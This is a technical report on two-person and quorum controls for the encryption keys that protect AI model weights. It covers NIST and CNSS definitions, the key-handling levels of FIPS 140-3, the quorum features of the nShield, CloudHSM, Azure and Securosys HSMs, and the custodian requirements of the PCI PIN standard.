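If the manager's phone shows only a request number and a button, the approval adds little protection. To judge the request, the manager needs to see which weights are leaving, where they are going and who asked.

NIST's counterpart for organisations outside the government, SP 800-172, sets enhanced requirements for protecting controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive government information that is not classified. One requirement in the 2021 edition, as reproduced in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.1.1e*, is to use dual authorization for critical or sensitive operations affecting that information. NIST replaced that edition in May 2026, and NIST's glossary cites the new edition as the source of the definition of dual authorization quoted above.

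An AI company would have to use dual authorization under SP 800-172 only if an agency selected that requirement and wrote it into a contract, and then only for operations affecting the government's information. The company's own weights would not automatically qualify. NIST intends agencies to put the enhanced requirements into contracts, but Pillitteri and Ross (2026), in *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*, do not expect agencies to select all of them. The law firm Wiley, in *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), describes them as recommended controls for information associated with a "high value asset" or "critical program".

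### Separation of duties

SP 800-53 treats separation of duties as a different control, AC-5, and includes it in the moderate and high baselines. An organisation must identify and document the duties that different people should perform, and set access rights to match. For example, staff who administer access controls should not also administer audit logs.

Under separation of duties, each person can still finish their own task alone. An administrator with the right to export a key can do so without asking the auditor, who may only learn of it later. Dual authorization would block the export until a second person approved it. An agency can therefore separate duties properly, meet the high baseline, and still let one person take a key.

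Separation of duties can have the same effect as dual control if every way to reach an outcome requires two people with different duties. Suppose one team writes the software that handles decrypted weights but can't install it, and another team installs it but can't change it. A programmer who adds malicious code then needs an installer to miss or ignore it. This protection works only if installers check what they install and no emergency account can do both jobs.

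### Two-person integrity

The US rules for national security systems use the term two-person integrity. CNSSI 4009, the glossary of the interagency Committee on National Security Systems, defines it as a system of storage and handling that prevents individual access by requiring at least two authorized people to be present, each able to detect incorrect or unauthorized security procedures. An earlier edition, titled *National Information Assurance (IA) Glossary*, applied to all federal departments and agencies, and to supporting contractors that handled classified or controlled unclassified information or used national security systems.

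NIST defines dual authorization in almost the same words as two-person integrity, but requires both people to act as well as be present. Under two-person integrity, one person may do all the work while the other watches. A computer cannot easily detect whether somebody is watching, but it can block the operation until a second person has logged in and approved it.

Glossaries define two-person integrity, but the obligation to use it comes from rules such as the Air Force's 1997 requirement for Top Secret keying material. Those rules left the whole key readable once the safe was open, so they protected it less well than split knowledge would have. Two-person integrity is better suited to objects that an organisation cannot usefully split, such as a storage drive on its way to be destroyed.

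### The terms compared

| Term and source | Who must take part | Must both be present? | May either learn the key? | Is it mandatory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual control (PCI PIN standard) | Two or more entities, usually people; no one person may be able to act alone | They must act in concert; the definition does not mention presence | No, when people handle the key by hand | Yes, for organisations that the card brands hold to the standard |
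| Dual control (NIST's 2025 key guidance draft) | No glossary definition in the current 2020 edition | Not specified | Not specified | No; one option for printed keys |
| Multiparty control (SP 800-130) | Any k of n authorized entities | Both logged on, in the framework's example | Not addressed for approvals; with key splitting, k − 1 participants learn nothing | Documenting it is required; using it is recommended |
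| Dual authorization (SP 800-53 and SP 800-172) | Two authorized people | Yes in NIST's glossary; AC-3(2) speaks of approval | Not addressed | Not in any SP 800-53 baseline; agencies may select it or put it in contracts |
| Separation of duties (SP 800-53, AC-5) | Different people for different tasks | No | Not addressed | In the moderate and high baselines |
| Two-person integrity (CNSSI 4009) | At least two authorized people able to detect errors | Yes | Yes, if the material is readable | Where another rule requires it, as the Air Force's did for Top Secret keys |

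## What FIPS 140-3 validation requires when keys enter or leave a module

NIST's key guidance and control catalogue mostly let an organisation decide where it needs a second person, but FIPS 140-3 gives HSM makers less freedom when keys enter or leave a module. At the upper two of its four security levels, a plaintext secret key can enter or leave only in parts, and the module must authenticate an operator separately for each part. But once the key is inside, one authorised operator can use it at any security level, unless the vendor has built in a quorum and the customer has turned it on.

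### How a module gets its certificate

FIPS 140-3 contains few technical requirements of its own. According to the Federal Register notice (2019), it uses two international documents because companies now build and sell commercial cryptography worldwide. ISO/IEC 19790:2012 contains the requirements, and ISO/IEC 24759:2017 contains the tests. ISO/IEC 19790 lets a validation authority make some changes, and NIST publishes its changes in the SP 800-140 series. *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020) covers the changes to the tests.

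Anyone who wants the exact clauses has to buy them from ISO or request one of NIST's free copies. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* reports that the agency has given out just over 150 so far. A legislature that wrote FIPS 140-3 into a rule for model weights would therefore refer companies to a text that most of the public cannot read for free.

The test document breaks each requirement into a statement of what must be true, the evidence the vendor must supply and the checks the tester must carry out. The testing laboratory atsec counted the statements and checks in its *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements Introduced with FIPS 140-3 (ISO/IEC 19790)* (2020). A Level 3 module is subject to 329 statements and 480 checks, up from 249 and 367 under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2. Of these, 31 statements and 55 checks cover the management of keys and other secrets.

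An accredited laboratory does this work for the vendor and sends its report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Government reviewers then decide whether the laboratory's evidence is good enough. The programme thus "validates third-party assertions" that a module meets the standard (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026).

A module receives a level in each of several areas, such as authentication, physical security and key management, and its overall level is the lowest of these. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026), the public queue for validation, includes an Apple key store labelled "SL2/PHY3", which appears to mean Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security. The queue also lists separate Level 2 and Level 3 versions of a Motorola Solutions HSM. Buyers therefore can't infer from the name "HSM" or a Level 3 rating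 for physical security that a device follows the Level 3 rule on plaintext keys.

### Whom the module recognises

A module can enforce a two-person rule only if it can tell people apart. A Level 1 module does not have to authenticate anyone. A Level 2 module must at least authenticate a role, such as the crypto officer who manages keys and settings. If five engineers shared the crypto officer's password, the module would treat them as the same operator.

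Level 3 requires identity-based authentication, so the module must identify the individual operator and check that they may take the requested role. Level 4 adds a second factor, such as a smart card as well as a PIN. From Level 2 upwards, as atsec points out, the module itself must enforce the authentication rules rather than rely on written instructions to staff. The module must also make operators replace any default password or PIN after its first use. Otherwise, a custodian who had read the manual could log in as a colleague who had not yet set their own password.

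### Loading a plaintext key, level by level

Suppose one of the AI company's HSMs has failed, and staff must load the backup of a 256-bit key-encryption key into a replacement. NIST's Implementation Guidance, which interprets the standard for laboratories, covers this in entry 9.5.A. The entry classifies keys by how they travel to the module (by hand or over a network) and how they enter it (typed in directly or read electronically). A key on a smart card that a custodian carries to the machine counts as distributed by hand, even though a reader reads it electronically.

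At every security level, keys that arrive over a network must be encrypted, except when a software module exchanges keys with programs on the same computer. Keys sent over wireless links must always be encrypted. The levels differ mainly in their rules for plaintext keys that people bring to the module.

At Level 1, a technician can type the key as 64 hexadecimal digits. The module must catch typing errors, either with an error-detecting code or by having the technician enter the key twice, but it doesn't have to authenticate the technician. At Level 2, the technician must first log in to a role. The technician may still enter the key whole, through a port that also carries other traffic, and one person may see all of it.

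At Level 3, the detailed clause in ISO/IEC 19790 says that plaintext secret and private keys must enter or leave a module through a trusted channel under split knowledge. Other secrets, such as passwords, may pass whole through a trusted channel. The standard's summary table could be misread as allowing this for plaintext keys too, because it lists encryption, a trusted channel and split-knowledge procedures as alternatives for keys carried by hand.

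A trusted channel is a link between the module and the point where a custodian enters or receives the secret. It must prevent anyone along the link from reading, changing or replacing the secret, and the module must indicate when the channel is in use. A PIN pad plugged into a dedicated port on the HSM can provide such a channel. If the custodians typed their components on an ordinary laptop instead, malicious software could record both and give an attacker the key, even though each custodian had seen only one component.

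The clause also requires that rebuilding the key take at least two components and that the module perform a separate identity-based authentication for each. (ISO/IEC 19790 also uses "component" for threshold shares, and its definition of split knowledge allows schemes that need only some of the shares.) In the example, Alice logs in and enters her component on the PIN pad, then Bob logs in and enters his, and the module combines the two internally.

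Level 4 keeps this procedure and also requires multi-factor authentication for each component. A thief who had watched Alice type her PIN would still need her card to enter her component.

| Level | Minimum authentication | How a plaintext secret key carried by hand may enter or leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Whole, through a shared port |
| 2 | By role | Whole, through a shared port |
| 3 | By identity | As at least two components, through a trusted channel, with a separate authentication for each |
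| 4 | By identity, with more than one factor | As at Level 3, with multi-factor authentication for each component |

The same rules apply when a key leaves the module, as when the company first made its backup. A vendor can also meet Level 3 by building a module that never accepts or releases a plaintext key, in which case the rules on key components don't apply.

These rules have been stable since the start of 2024. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* (2026), which logs changes to the guidance up to 20 November 2026, lists only two changes to entry 9.5.A in that period, both concerning footnotes.

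### Where one person can still get through

The module identifies operators by their accounts and cannot detect whether two accounts belong to the same person. ISO/IEC 19790's definition of split knowledge refers to "separate entities" entering the components, and the clause on authentication requires a separate login for each. But if an administrator creates two operator accounts and keeps both cards, the module will treat that person as two operators. The company that owns the HSM is responsible for preventing this.

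Encrypted output leaves a larger gap, because a key that leaves the module encrypted need not be split, and the clause on output does not restrict who can decrypt it. Suppose an administrator generates a key pair on a laptop and loads the public key into the HSM. If the HSM will wrap the company's key-encryption key under that public key, the administrator can take the wrapped key and unwrap it on the laptop. One person then has the key in plaintext, even though it left the module encrypted, as Level 3 allows.

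Many HSMs can block this by marking a key as non-exportable or by limiting which keys may wrap others, but those settings depend on the product and the customer. A rule for model weights that borrowed the Level 3 clause should therefore add that no single person may control a key used to wrap the protected key for export.

The standard also requires a module to perform two independent internal actions before it outputs a plaintext secret, so that a single fault in the device doesn't release a key by accident. According to atsec's summary, the same precaution applies when an operator enables a module to perform cryptography without waiting for a request. The two actions don't require two people, so one person could still release a key from a product that a vendor truthfully advertises as needing two independent actions.

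### What changed from FIPS 140-2

Many HSMs in service were validated under the older standard, NIST's *FIPS 140-2*, but they lack fairly little protection on this point. At Levels 3 and 4, *FIPS 140-2* already required that plaintext keys distributed by hand enter the module as two or more components, with the operator separately authenticated for each.

atsec lists two additions for split knowledge: the trusted channel at Levels 3 and 4, and multi-factor authentication at Level 4. The first is partly a matter of definition. FIPS 140-2 required components to go directly into the module, without passing through another system that might store or combine them, and gave a trusted path or a directly attached cable as examples. FIPS 140-3 turns that instruction into a defined feature that a laboratory can test. Multi-factor authentication is new in substance, because the older standard treated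 Levels 3 and 4 alike here.

FIPS 140-2 was better in one respect, because it required documentation proving that a scheme met the rule in NIST's key guidance that someone with one component too few learns nothing about the key except its length. The definition in ISO/IEC 19790 requires that components "individually" share no knowledge of the key. The two conditions are the same for two components. If three are needed, the newer definition alone would permit a design in which any two holders could together learn part of the key, so a rule for weights should use the older wording.

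### Using a key takes one operator

No level of FIPS 140-3 requires a quorum for ordinary key use. Even a Level 4 module may decrypt, sign or unwrap at the request of a single authenticated operator with the right role. The standard also does not require different people to administer keys and to use them. The only role a module must support is crypto officer, and atsec notes that the user role is now optional.

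The optional feature mentioned above, self-initiated cryptographic output, lets a module carry out cryptographic operations without an operator's request, even with nobody present. That makes sense for a device that encrypts network traffic all day, but it shows that the standard does not assume people approve each use of a key.

For encrypted model weights, this matters more than the rule on loading. Staff load a key-encryption key perhaps a few times in its life, but servers may need the HSM to unwrap a data-encryption key every time they start. The HSM can return that key through an encrypted connection, so the Level 3 rule doesn't require a second person. The key then sits in the server's memory, where an engineer with enough access can read it.

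Any cryptographic software on that server is also subject to weaker rules. ISO/IEC 19790 limits software modules running on general-purpose operating systems to Level 2, so the requirement to split plaintext keys does not apply to them. Two of Apple's software modules in the current queue are labelled Level 1.

FIPS 140-3 also allows a single operator to erase keys, a service that every module must offer. An AI company that fears sabotage therefore needs a device with a stricter setting, or a backup that the same employee can't reach.

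### Reading a security policy

A customer who wants a quorum has to look for it in the module's security policy, a public document that comes with the certificate. ISO/IEC 19790 prescribes the contents and their order, which makes policies fairly easy to compare. The relevant parts describe how operators in each role authenticate, which role may call each service, and how each key enters and leaves the module. If they describe a quorum, the customer still needs to check which services it covers, since a device might require three people to restore a backup but only one to export a wrapped key.

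Entrust's *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module* is an example of such a policy. It rates the module at Level 3 overall and gives a separate level for each area. From the overall rating, a buyer can infer that one custodian cannot load a whole plaintext secret key, but not how many administrators must approve other operations. On nShield devices, the customer sets that number when creating the administrator smart cards. Two companies with the same model and certificate could therefore have different requirements, such as three cards at one company and one at the other.

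The policy also has to match the device. Thales (2024) is revision T of the policy for a competing HSM, the Luna K7, and it mostly changes how the document lists algorithms and self-tests. Submissions for both the nShield 5s and the Luna K7 were in the queue again in November 2026, although both already had published policies. A buyer should therefore compare the firmware version on the certificate with the version on the machine, because a familiar product name is weak evidence that the two match.

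### What a certificate does not cover

NIST's *Validated Modules* states that a certificate applies to a module, which may be only one component of the product a customer buys. The standard has no requirements on the supply chain or on the supplier's reliability, reputation or ownership, so laboratories don't assess them. NIST also has not verified vendors' descriptions of their modules. It advises federal buyers to get a signed letter stating that the product is or contains a validated module and that this module provides all the cryptographic services, and to check the letter against the official entry.

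A vendor with only algorithm certificates does not meet FIPS 140-3. These certificates show that a device computes a cipher correctly, but such a device could still release its keys to anyone who requests them.

The supply chain may be the most serious omission for an AI company. A dishonest employee at an HSM maker could add a hidden way to extract keys, and the laboratory might miss it. An attacker could then steal the key even if the customer's custodians followed every rule on split knowledge. Validation makes crude flaws less likely but can't rule out a deliberately hidden one.

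The laboratory also doesn't visit the customer to check who holds the cards or whether anyone has enabled the quorum. Assessors under the payment industry's PIN standard do check some of these things.

### Old certificates and waiting times

The transition from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3 has reached its end. The validation programme began validating modules to FIPS 140-3 on 22 September 2020 and stopped taking most new FIPS 140-2 submissions on 1 April 2022. Under NIST's timetable, federal agencies could rely on FIPS 140-2 certificates through 21 September 2026, after which they would move to a historical list. AMP Inc's *FIPS 140-2 Expiration Date*, a supplier's guide, still gave that date in August 2026.

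Agencies should not put modules with historical certificates into new systems, but they may keep using them in existing ones after weighing the risk. A revoked certificate, by contrast, no longer counts as evidence of compliance. A Level 3 HSM whose certificate became historical in September still requires two key components, but its owner loses the assurance that the certificate reflects current guidance. A private AI company can keep using the device unless a contract requires an active certificate.

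FIPS 140-3 certificates normally stay active for five years, so vendors must return to the validation queue repeatedly. Because of delays in the queue, the programme announced interim validation on 21 February 2024 for modules submitted before that year. Only 19 modules had completed FIPS 140-3 validation by then, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. atsec's conference report *Highlights from ICMC 2025* (2025) states that the programme had issued more than 147 interim validations.

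Modules submitted in 2025 still waited about a year. An Amazon module tracked in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* was on the list for at least 377 days, including 329 waiting for its review to begin. An Intel module, also tracked by sec-certs, took at least 341 days, including 250 before review. Lawlor (2025), from a testing laboratory, warned vendors in October that validation can take significantly more time and resources than they expect.

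Modules still queue for validation, but the first wait, for review to begin, seems to have become much shorter. On 30 November 2026, NIST listed 181 modules in process. Of those it named, thirteen were waiting for review to begin, and nine of these had entered that state since 28 October. The other four, all from the storage maker SK hynix, had been waiting since 2025. Since a laboratory must pay a fee before review can start, the programme isn't necessarily responsible for a long wait.

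Among the modules in review, the nShield 5s had been there longest, since 30 July. SafeLogic's experience also suggests faster progress. Its module entered the queue on 19 May 2026, and Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, expected validation before the end of the year. By 18 November, reviewers had sent comments and the programme was due to act next. None of these figures include the laboratory's testing, which comes first.

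Even a wait of six months matters for security, because a certificate covers only particular versions. If a vendor fixes a flaw in its firmware, the corrected version may lack a certificate until the programme accepts the change. A rule requiring AI companies to run only validated versions could force them to keep running firmware with a known flaw. It would be safer to let them install an urgent fix at once and give the vendor a fixed period to get it validated.

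### The 2025 edition of ISO/IEC 19790

In February 2025, ISO and IEC published a third edition of the underlying standard, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), along with new test requirements. According to atsec's *The Publication of ISO/IEC 19790:2025 and ISO/IEC 24759:2025* (2025), the programme's staff, laboratories and vendors helped to shape it, spending about five years on suggested improvements.

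The programme has not adopted the new edition. FIPS 140-3 cites the 2012 and 2017 documents by date, so a later edition does not replace them automatically. NIST still named the older pair when it updated its transition page in April 2026, and no switch appears in the log of guidance changes up to 20 November. Carolyn French, the new edition's lead editor, told the 2025 conference that parts of the edition would need further guidance from the programme. The new edition introduces concepts such as secure containers and device attestation, by which a device proves what it is.

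For now, a contract that requires "ISO/IEC 19790" without a date is ambiguous. An undated reference usually means the latest edition, but a FIPS 140-3 certificate issued today shows conformance to the 2012 edition. A rule for model weights could avoid this problem by naming FIPS 140-3 and the level required for key management.

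## How hardware security modules count approvals

FIPS 140-3 does not require a quorum for using a key, so a company that wants one depends on what HSM manufacturers and cloud providers have built. Their products follow two designs, both of which vendors call "m-of-n". In a share-based quorum, smart cards or other tokens hold shares of a secret, and the device can unlock a key only after enough shares are entered to rebuild that secret. In an approval-based quorum, the key is already whole inside the device, which performs an operation only after enough people have approved it. In either design, the quorum may cover only the administration of the HSM, so that any program with the right password can still use its keys.

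### Cards that hold shares

Entrust's *nShield Security World v13.9.6 Management Guide* (2026) describes a share-based system. A Security World consists of a set of smart cards, some encrypted files on ordinary computers, and one or more nShield HSMs that use the same master key. Administrator cards control recovery and configuration. Optional operator cards control the keys that applications use. For each card set, the customer chooses the total number of cards, N, and the number needed to authorise an action, K (the m of an m-of-n rule).

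Suppose the AI company protects its key-encryption key with a 3-of-5 operator card set and stores the key in an encrypted file on a server's disk. According to Entrust's *Managing card sets and softcards*, most applications load the card set when they start, so the request comes from a program rather than a person. Three custodians insert their cards in turn, and each types a passphrase if the card has one. The HSM then has enough fragments to rebuild the card set's own key, which it uses to decrypt the key-encryption key internally. Inserting a card counts as approval, so custodians don't sign anything. Operator cards work only with nShield HSMs from the same Security World, which limits where a thief could use stolen ones.

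Administrator cards work in a similar way when the company replaces a broken HSM. A technician runs a setup program that prompts for the cards. The new HSM reads K of them, rebuilds a secret, uses it to decrypt a stored copy of the master key, and keeps the key in permanent memory. From then on, the HSM can restart without the cards, and Entrust tells customers to lock them away somewhere else.

Entrust recommends making K larger than half of N but smaller than N, because if K equals N, one faulty card makes the whole set useless. With a 2-of-5 set, two separate pairs of people could each load the key without the other pair knowing, whereas with 3-of-5, any two groups of three share at least one member.

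A small administrator quorum can also bypass a larger operator quorum. By default, holders of the administrator cards can replace a lost operator card set by copying its keys to a new one. If a company has a 5-of-9 operator set but a 2-of-3 administrator set, two administrators with the recovery data could issue themselves new operator cards. The company can require more administrator cards for recovery or disable it, but only when creating the Security World. If recovery is disabled, the company permanently loses access to a key if it loses too many of the operator cards.

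Entrust's software has turned on audit logging by default since version 13.9. The log is tamper-evident and records when someone presents a card, but not each use of a key. Customers can choose to have each use logged when they generate a key. Entrust recommends this for important keys that are seldom used, because a frequently used key would produce a very long log. With the default settings, the AI company could see that custodians loaded its key on Monday, but not how often the program used it afterwards.

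Thales also uses shares in its Luna HSMs, but a separate PIN entry device combines them. Custodians plug tokens called PED keys into the device. According to Thales' *MofN Secret Sharing (quorum or multi-person access control)*, which covers an earlier Luna line, the device then passes the complete secret to the HSM. The HSM therefore can't detect how many people took part, so the customer has to trust the entry device to enforce the quorum. Luna HSMs that use passwords instead of PED keys have no dual control, according to Thales' *Multifactor Quorum Authentication*.

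### Approvals that people sign

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out HSMs under the name CloudHSM and gives them an approval-based quorum. Each approver has a private key for signing and registers the matching public key with the HSM, which can then check the signatures. In the older of the two command-line tools, an administrator who wants to create a user account goes through four steps:

1. The administrator logs in and asks the HSM for a quorum token, a small file that names the administrator and a type of service, in this case user management.
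2. Each approver signs a digest of the token (a short fingerprint of the file) with a private key, on a computer outside the HSM.
3. The administrator lists the approvers and their signatures in a second file and submits it to the HSM.
4. The HSM counts the valid approvals, and if there are enough, the administrator can carry out one operation.

The administrator who makes the request may also sign it. In AWS's example, the HSM requires two approvals and the first comes from the requester, so a quorum of two can be met by the requester and one colleague. A company that wants two independent reviewers would have to set the quorum to three.

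An approval is good for one operation and lapses if the administrator logs out or loses the connection. The HSM displays a countdown for each token, which shows the minimum time the HSM will keep it. The administrator may still be able to use the token after the countdown reaches zero. In the newer tool (AWS, 2025), the administrator attaches the signatures to the command itself, but an approval is still limited to one operation and one session.

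While a token is waiting, anyone who lists the tokens can see who has approved it. The token disappears from the list once the administrator has used it, so the company should keep the signed approval files, which name each approver. The HSM's users can't alter these files without invalidating the signatures. The user guide also advises customers to monitor the HSM's audit logs.

### Recovering an HSM in Azure

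Microsoft's cloud service, Azure Managed HSM, uses shares for disaster recovery. When a customer sets up an HSM, the service creates a package called the security domain, which the customer needs to restore the HSM elsewhere. The package contains credentials and encryption keys that otherwise never leave the service's protected environment in readable form, according to Microsoft's *Key sovereignty, availability, performance, and scalability in Managed HSM*.

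The customer creates at least three RSA key pairs, sends the public keys to the service and chooses how many of the private keys recovery will require. According to Microsoft, the HSM then encrypts the security domain with those public keys, using Shamir's secret sharing. The customer must download the encrypted package before the HSM becomes active, so nobody can use the HSM before setting up recovery.

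If the HSM is lost, an administrator creates a new one and puts it into recovery mode. The new HSM issues a public key, called an exchange key. The custodians bring enough private keys to decrypt the package, and a program encrypts it again with the exchange key. The administrator then uploads the result to the new HSM. Microsoft's *az keyvault security-domain* notes that the program can run on a computer with no network connection. This matters because the program appears to decrypt the package on that computer, where malicious software could copy it.

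This quorum is not used in daily operation. In Microsoft's recovery instructions, the account that creates the replacement HSM can perform every operation on it and is at first the only account with any rights over it. After that, access to the keys depends on Microsoft's access roles, which are separate from the security domain.

### Which operations a quorum covers

AWS publishes a list of the operations that a CloudHSM quorum can guard. The table sets it beside the other two systems.

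| Operation | nShield card sets | CloudHSM quorum | Azure security domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating users | A new operator card set takes no existing card by default, or one card in FIPS Level 3 mode | Yes, and also deleting users and changing their passwords | No |
| Changing policy | Administrator cards, for the few settings that can change after creation | Yes, for quorum values and, on one type of HSM, rules on client certificates | No |
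| Exporting or restoring keys | Administrator cards, for loading a replacement HSM or replacing operator cards | Yes, for wrapping, unwrapping and sharing a key | Yes, for recovery |
| Using a key | Operator cards, for loading the key but not for each use | Signing only | No |

An administrator with enough access to the host computer can erase an nShield HSM without any cards, which FIPS 140-3 allows. The company can restore the HSM if it still has the administrator cards and a backup of the encrypted files.

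### When one password is enough

CloudHSM separates administrators, who can't encrypt, decrypt or sign, from crypto users, who own and use keys. A company could therefore require three approvals for every new account and still have an application that decrypts repeatedly with one crypto user's name and password. Anyone who finds those credentials in a configuration file and can reach the HSM over the network can decrypt too.

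Software vendors' instructions suggest that this arrangement is common. Keyfactor, which makes software for issuing digital certificates, tells customers to connect a root certificate authority to CloudHSM by entering a single crypto user's name and password. Every other certificate in an organisation depends on the root authority's key, so that key is among the most sensitive a company can have. According to Thales' *Managing an AWS CloudHSM Key Store from CCKM*, Amazon's key management service also logs in to a customer's CloudHSM cluster as one crypto user, named kmsuser.

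On nShield devices, a customer can protect a key with the master key alone. Using that key requires no card or passphrase, and any copy of the right application can use it on any server with an HSM from that Security World. Entrust considers this suitable for web servers that must recover immediately after a restart. Even a 5-of-9 administrator card set would not slow down an intruder who controlled one of those servers.

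An administrative quorum still protects keys indirectly. Otherwise, a CloudHSM administrator acting alone could change a crypto user's password, log in as that user and start decrypting. A quorum on user management requires the administrator to persuade a colleague to sign first.

The key's owner can also easily limit what a stolen application password can do by sharing the key with the application's account instead of letting that account own it. According to AWS, a crypto user who has only shared access can use the key but cannot export it, delete it, or share it with anyone else. A thief with that password could decrypt data while connected to the HSM but could not take the key out of it.

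### Quorums on the key itself

A crypto user can also set a quorum on an individual CloudHSM key when generating, importing or unwrapping it. An example in AWS's *Generate a symmetric AES key with CloudHSM CLI* creates a key that takes four approvals to manage and two to use. The owner shares the key with three other users, because a key must have at least as many associated users as its largest quorum.

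The example's requirement for two approvals doesn't appear to cover decryption. The key can encrypt and decrypt, but AWS lists only signing under key use. AWS puts unwrapping under key management, so a company could require approvals before the HSM unwraps a data-encryption key, but not before it decrypts a file directly.

Securosys, a Swiss HSM manufacturer, offers finer control. Its customers can give a private key a policy with a separate rule for each action, and each rule can combine several groups of approvers. In one of Securosys's examples, decryption requires approval from one of seven board members and three of six security officers. A rule can also set a minimum delay before approvers may submit approvals and a deadline for submitting them.

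Here too, an approver is a public key, and the matching private key can belong to a machine. In another example, a fraud detection program can block a key by itself. This seems a sensible job for a program because a false alarm causes only an interruption. Letting programs approve decryption would be riskier, for the same reason that letting servers hold key shares is.

### One person with several cards

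An HSM can't detect whether several cards, or several user accounts, belong to one person. A manager who holds three cards from a 3-of-5 set can therefore load the key alone, and no rule like the payment industry's limit on shares per person prevents this.

Entrust's safeguard is a separate passphrase for each card, which works if each custodian chooses their own and keeps it secret. By default, changing a passphrase requires the old one. When creating the Security World, a customer can choose to let administrator cards override a forgotten passphrase, but the administrators can then also take over a card whose owner still remembers the passphrase.

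Microsoft's *Quickstart* shows how easily one person can end up holding a quorum of keys. It sets up a 2-of-3 security domain with three certificates from the same folder, and a reader who follows the commands on one laptop will have all three private keys. But Microsoft recommends several key pairs so that no single person controls recovery. The download command needs only the public keys, so three custodians could each generate a pair on their own computer without sharing the private key.

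The danger with CloudHSM is that an administrator could create a second account and use it to approve their own requests. Requiring a quorum for user management prevents this, because a colleague must then approve any new account. The company should still check accounts created before the quorum took effect. It also needs to protect the approvers' private keys, because AWS uses the same key pair for approvals and multi-factor login. A thief who has an administrator's private key and password can both log in and sign approvals.

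### Quorums that stay open

The type of card set determines how long a program can keep using a key after custodians load it. With a standard nShield set, the HSM removes the key from memory as soon as someone takes the last required card out of the reader. With a persistent set, the key stays in memory after the custodians remove their cards, until the program disconnects, a time limit runs out, or someone clears the HSM or cuts its power. The customer chooses the type when creating the card set and cannot change it later.

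A standard set gives little protection if someone leaves the last card in the reader so that the server keeps working. Entrust says to do this only if the organisation's security policy allows it. With a 3-of-5 set, a company could load the key on three HSMs by leaving one card in each, since three cards would remain for the third HSM after the first two were loaded.

Authorisations for creating keys and card sets can also last too long. Entrust's *Operator Card Sets (OCS)* explains that, in FIPS Level 3 mode, someone creating a new card set has to insert an authorising card only once per session. If they then leave the screen unattended, a passer-by could create another card set without an authorising card.

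The strictest documented limit is in a mode that Entrust built for a European certification standard. In this mode, customers can limit how many times certain keys work after each authorisation, up to 9,999, and can also set a time limit. CloudHSM needs no such limit for the operations its quorum covers, because each approval allows only one operation.

### What approvers can see

The token that CloudHSM approvers sign identifies the requester and the type of service but not the exact operation. An administrator could ask colleagues to approve a new account for a backup program and then use their signatures to change a crypto user's password. Both operations belong to user management, so the HSM would accept the token for either.

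Each token allows only one operation and is tied to one administrator's session, which reduces the damage but would not stop the substitution. A careful approver could watch the administrator type the command, or check the user list and audit log afterwards, but a changed password would not show up as a new name on the list.

Custodians who use card sets learn even less, because they insert their cards without seeing the data that the program will decrypt. Entrust acknowledges that a Security World can establish whether a user may use a key but not whether the message sent with it is accurate. Its documented remedy is to log each use of the key, which helps investigators afterwards. A delay, which Securosys calls a timelock, can help before the key is used by giving approvers time to ask the requester what the operation is for.

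### Who can change the quorum

CloudHSM has a separate quorum for changing quorums, and it accepts a change only with as many approvals as the current value requires. AWS states that the quorum for changing quorums must never be lower than the one for user management. Yet its example starts with two approvals required for user management and only one for changing quorums, and a single administrator then raises the lower number without anyone else's approval. AWS doesn't explain whether that administrator could have lowered the user-management quorum instead, so a customer should raise both during setup and check the values before relying on them.

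Thales leaves a similar gap in CipherTrust Manager, its product for managing keys across many systems. In an early version, offered as a technical preview, an administrator could switch off a quorum without approval unless the customer also required a quorum for managing policies. For a later version, Thales tells customers in *Quorums* not to enable quorums for deleting keys or adding users to groups if they use certain connectors. In those installations, one administrator could presumably add an accomplice to a privileged group.

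On nShield devices, replacing the administrator cards with Entrust's command-line tool does not change the administrator quorum. An administrator could erase the HSM and create a new Security World with a quorum of one, but the old keys would be unreadable in that new Security World. Old administrator cards are a greater risk because they still work with any old backup of the encrypted files after a replacement. Entrust therefore recommends erasing the old cards as soon as the new set exists.

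## How payment rules govern custodians, rooms and records

Since an HSM cannot detect whether one person holds all the smart cards, somebody has to check the people, the room and the paperwork. Version 3.1 of the payment industry's PIN standard prescribes who may handle a key component, what kind of room they may print it in and what they must record afterwards. It also includes procedures for assessors to test each requirement.

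Following one key through the rules shows how they work. Suppose a payment processor forwards customers' PINs to a bank, and the two companies need a shared key-encryption key to wrap the keys that encrypt those PINs. They could set it up with public-key cryptography, but in this example they do it by hand. The processor generates the key as two components, and its custodians, Alice and Bob, send them to Carol and Dan at the bank.

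### Why each rule has a test

The first edition of the standard, in 2011, had requirements but no test procedures. The PCI Security Standards Council added them in December 2014, and most now draw on several kinds of evidence. The assessor reads the written procedure, interviews the staff who follow it, watches them carry it out and examines records of earlier times they did so.

Each kind of evidence can expose a failure that the others miss. A written procedure may require two people for every key loading, but nobody may have read it in years. Staff may describe the procedure perfectly in an interview but have only one working lock. Two people will almost certainly turn up when an assessor is watching, but that reveals little about loadings months earlier. To check those, the assessor depends on records that the company wrote itself.

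A published test also leaves less room for argument about what counts as proof. For example, the company must ensure that no single person can learn a key at any point while it is being generated. To test this, the assessor watches a demonstration from start to finish and checks the logs to confirm that at least two people took part in generating past keys. The drawback is that the company can also read the tests and rehearse for them.

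Assessors also run a few tests that are harder to rehearse. They open a random sample of cash machines to see whether anyone has stuck a key or component inside. They also check that a portable key-loading device does not keep a key after delivering it, for instance by trying to make it output the same key twice.

### Generating the key

The processor must generate the key or its components inside a secure cryptographic device. It can use the approved key-generation function of a PCI-approved device or of an HSM validated under FIPS 140 at Level 3 or above. The PCI Security Standards Council also accepts a device if an independent laboratory has certified the device's random number generator against SP 800-22, a set of statistical tests from NIST.

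I find that last option the least reassuring. Statistical tests can catch a generator that favours some values over others, but a generator could pass them all even if an attacker knows the number it starts from.

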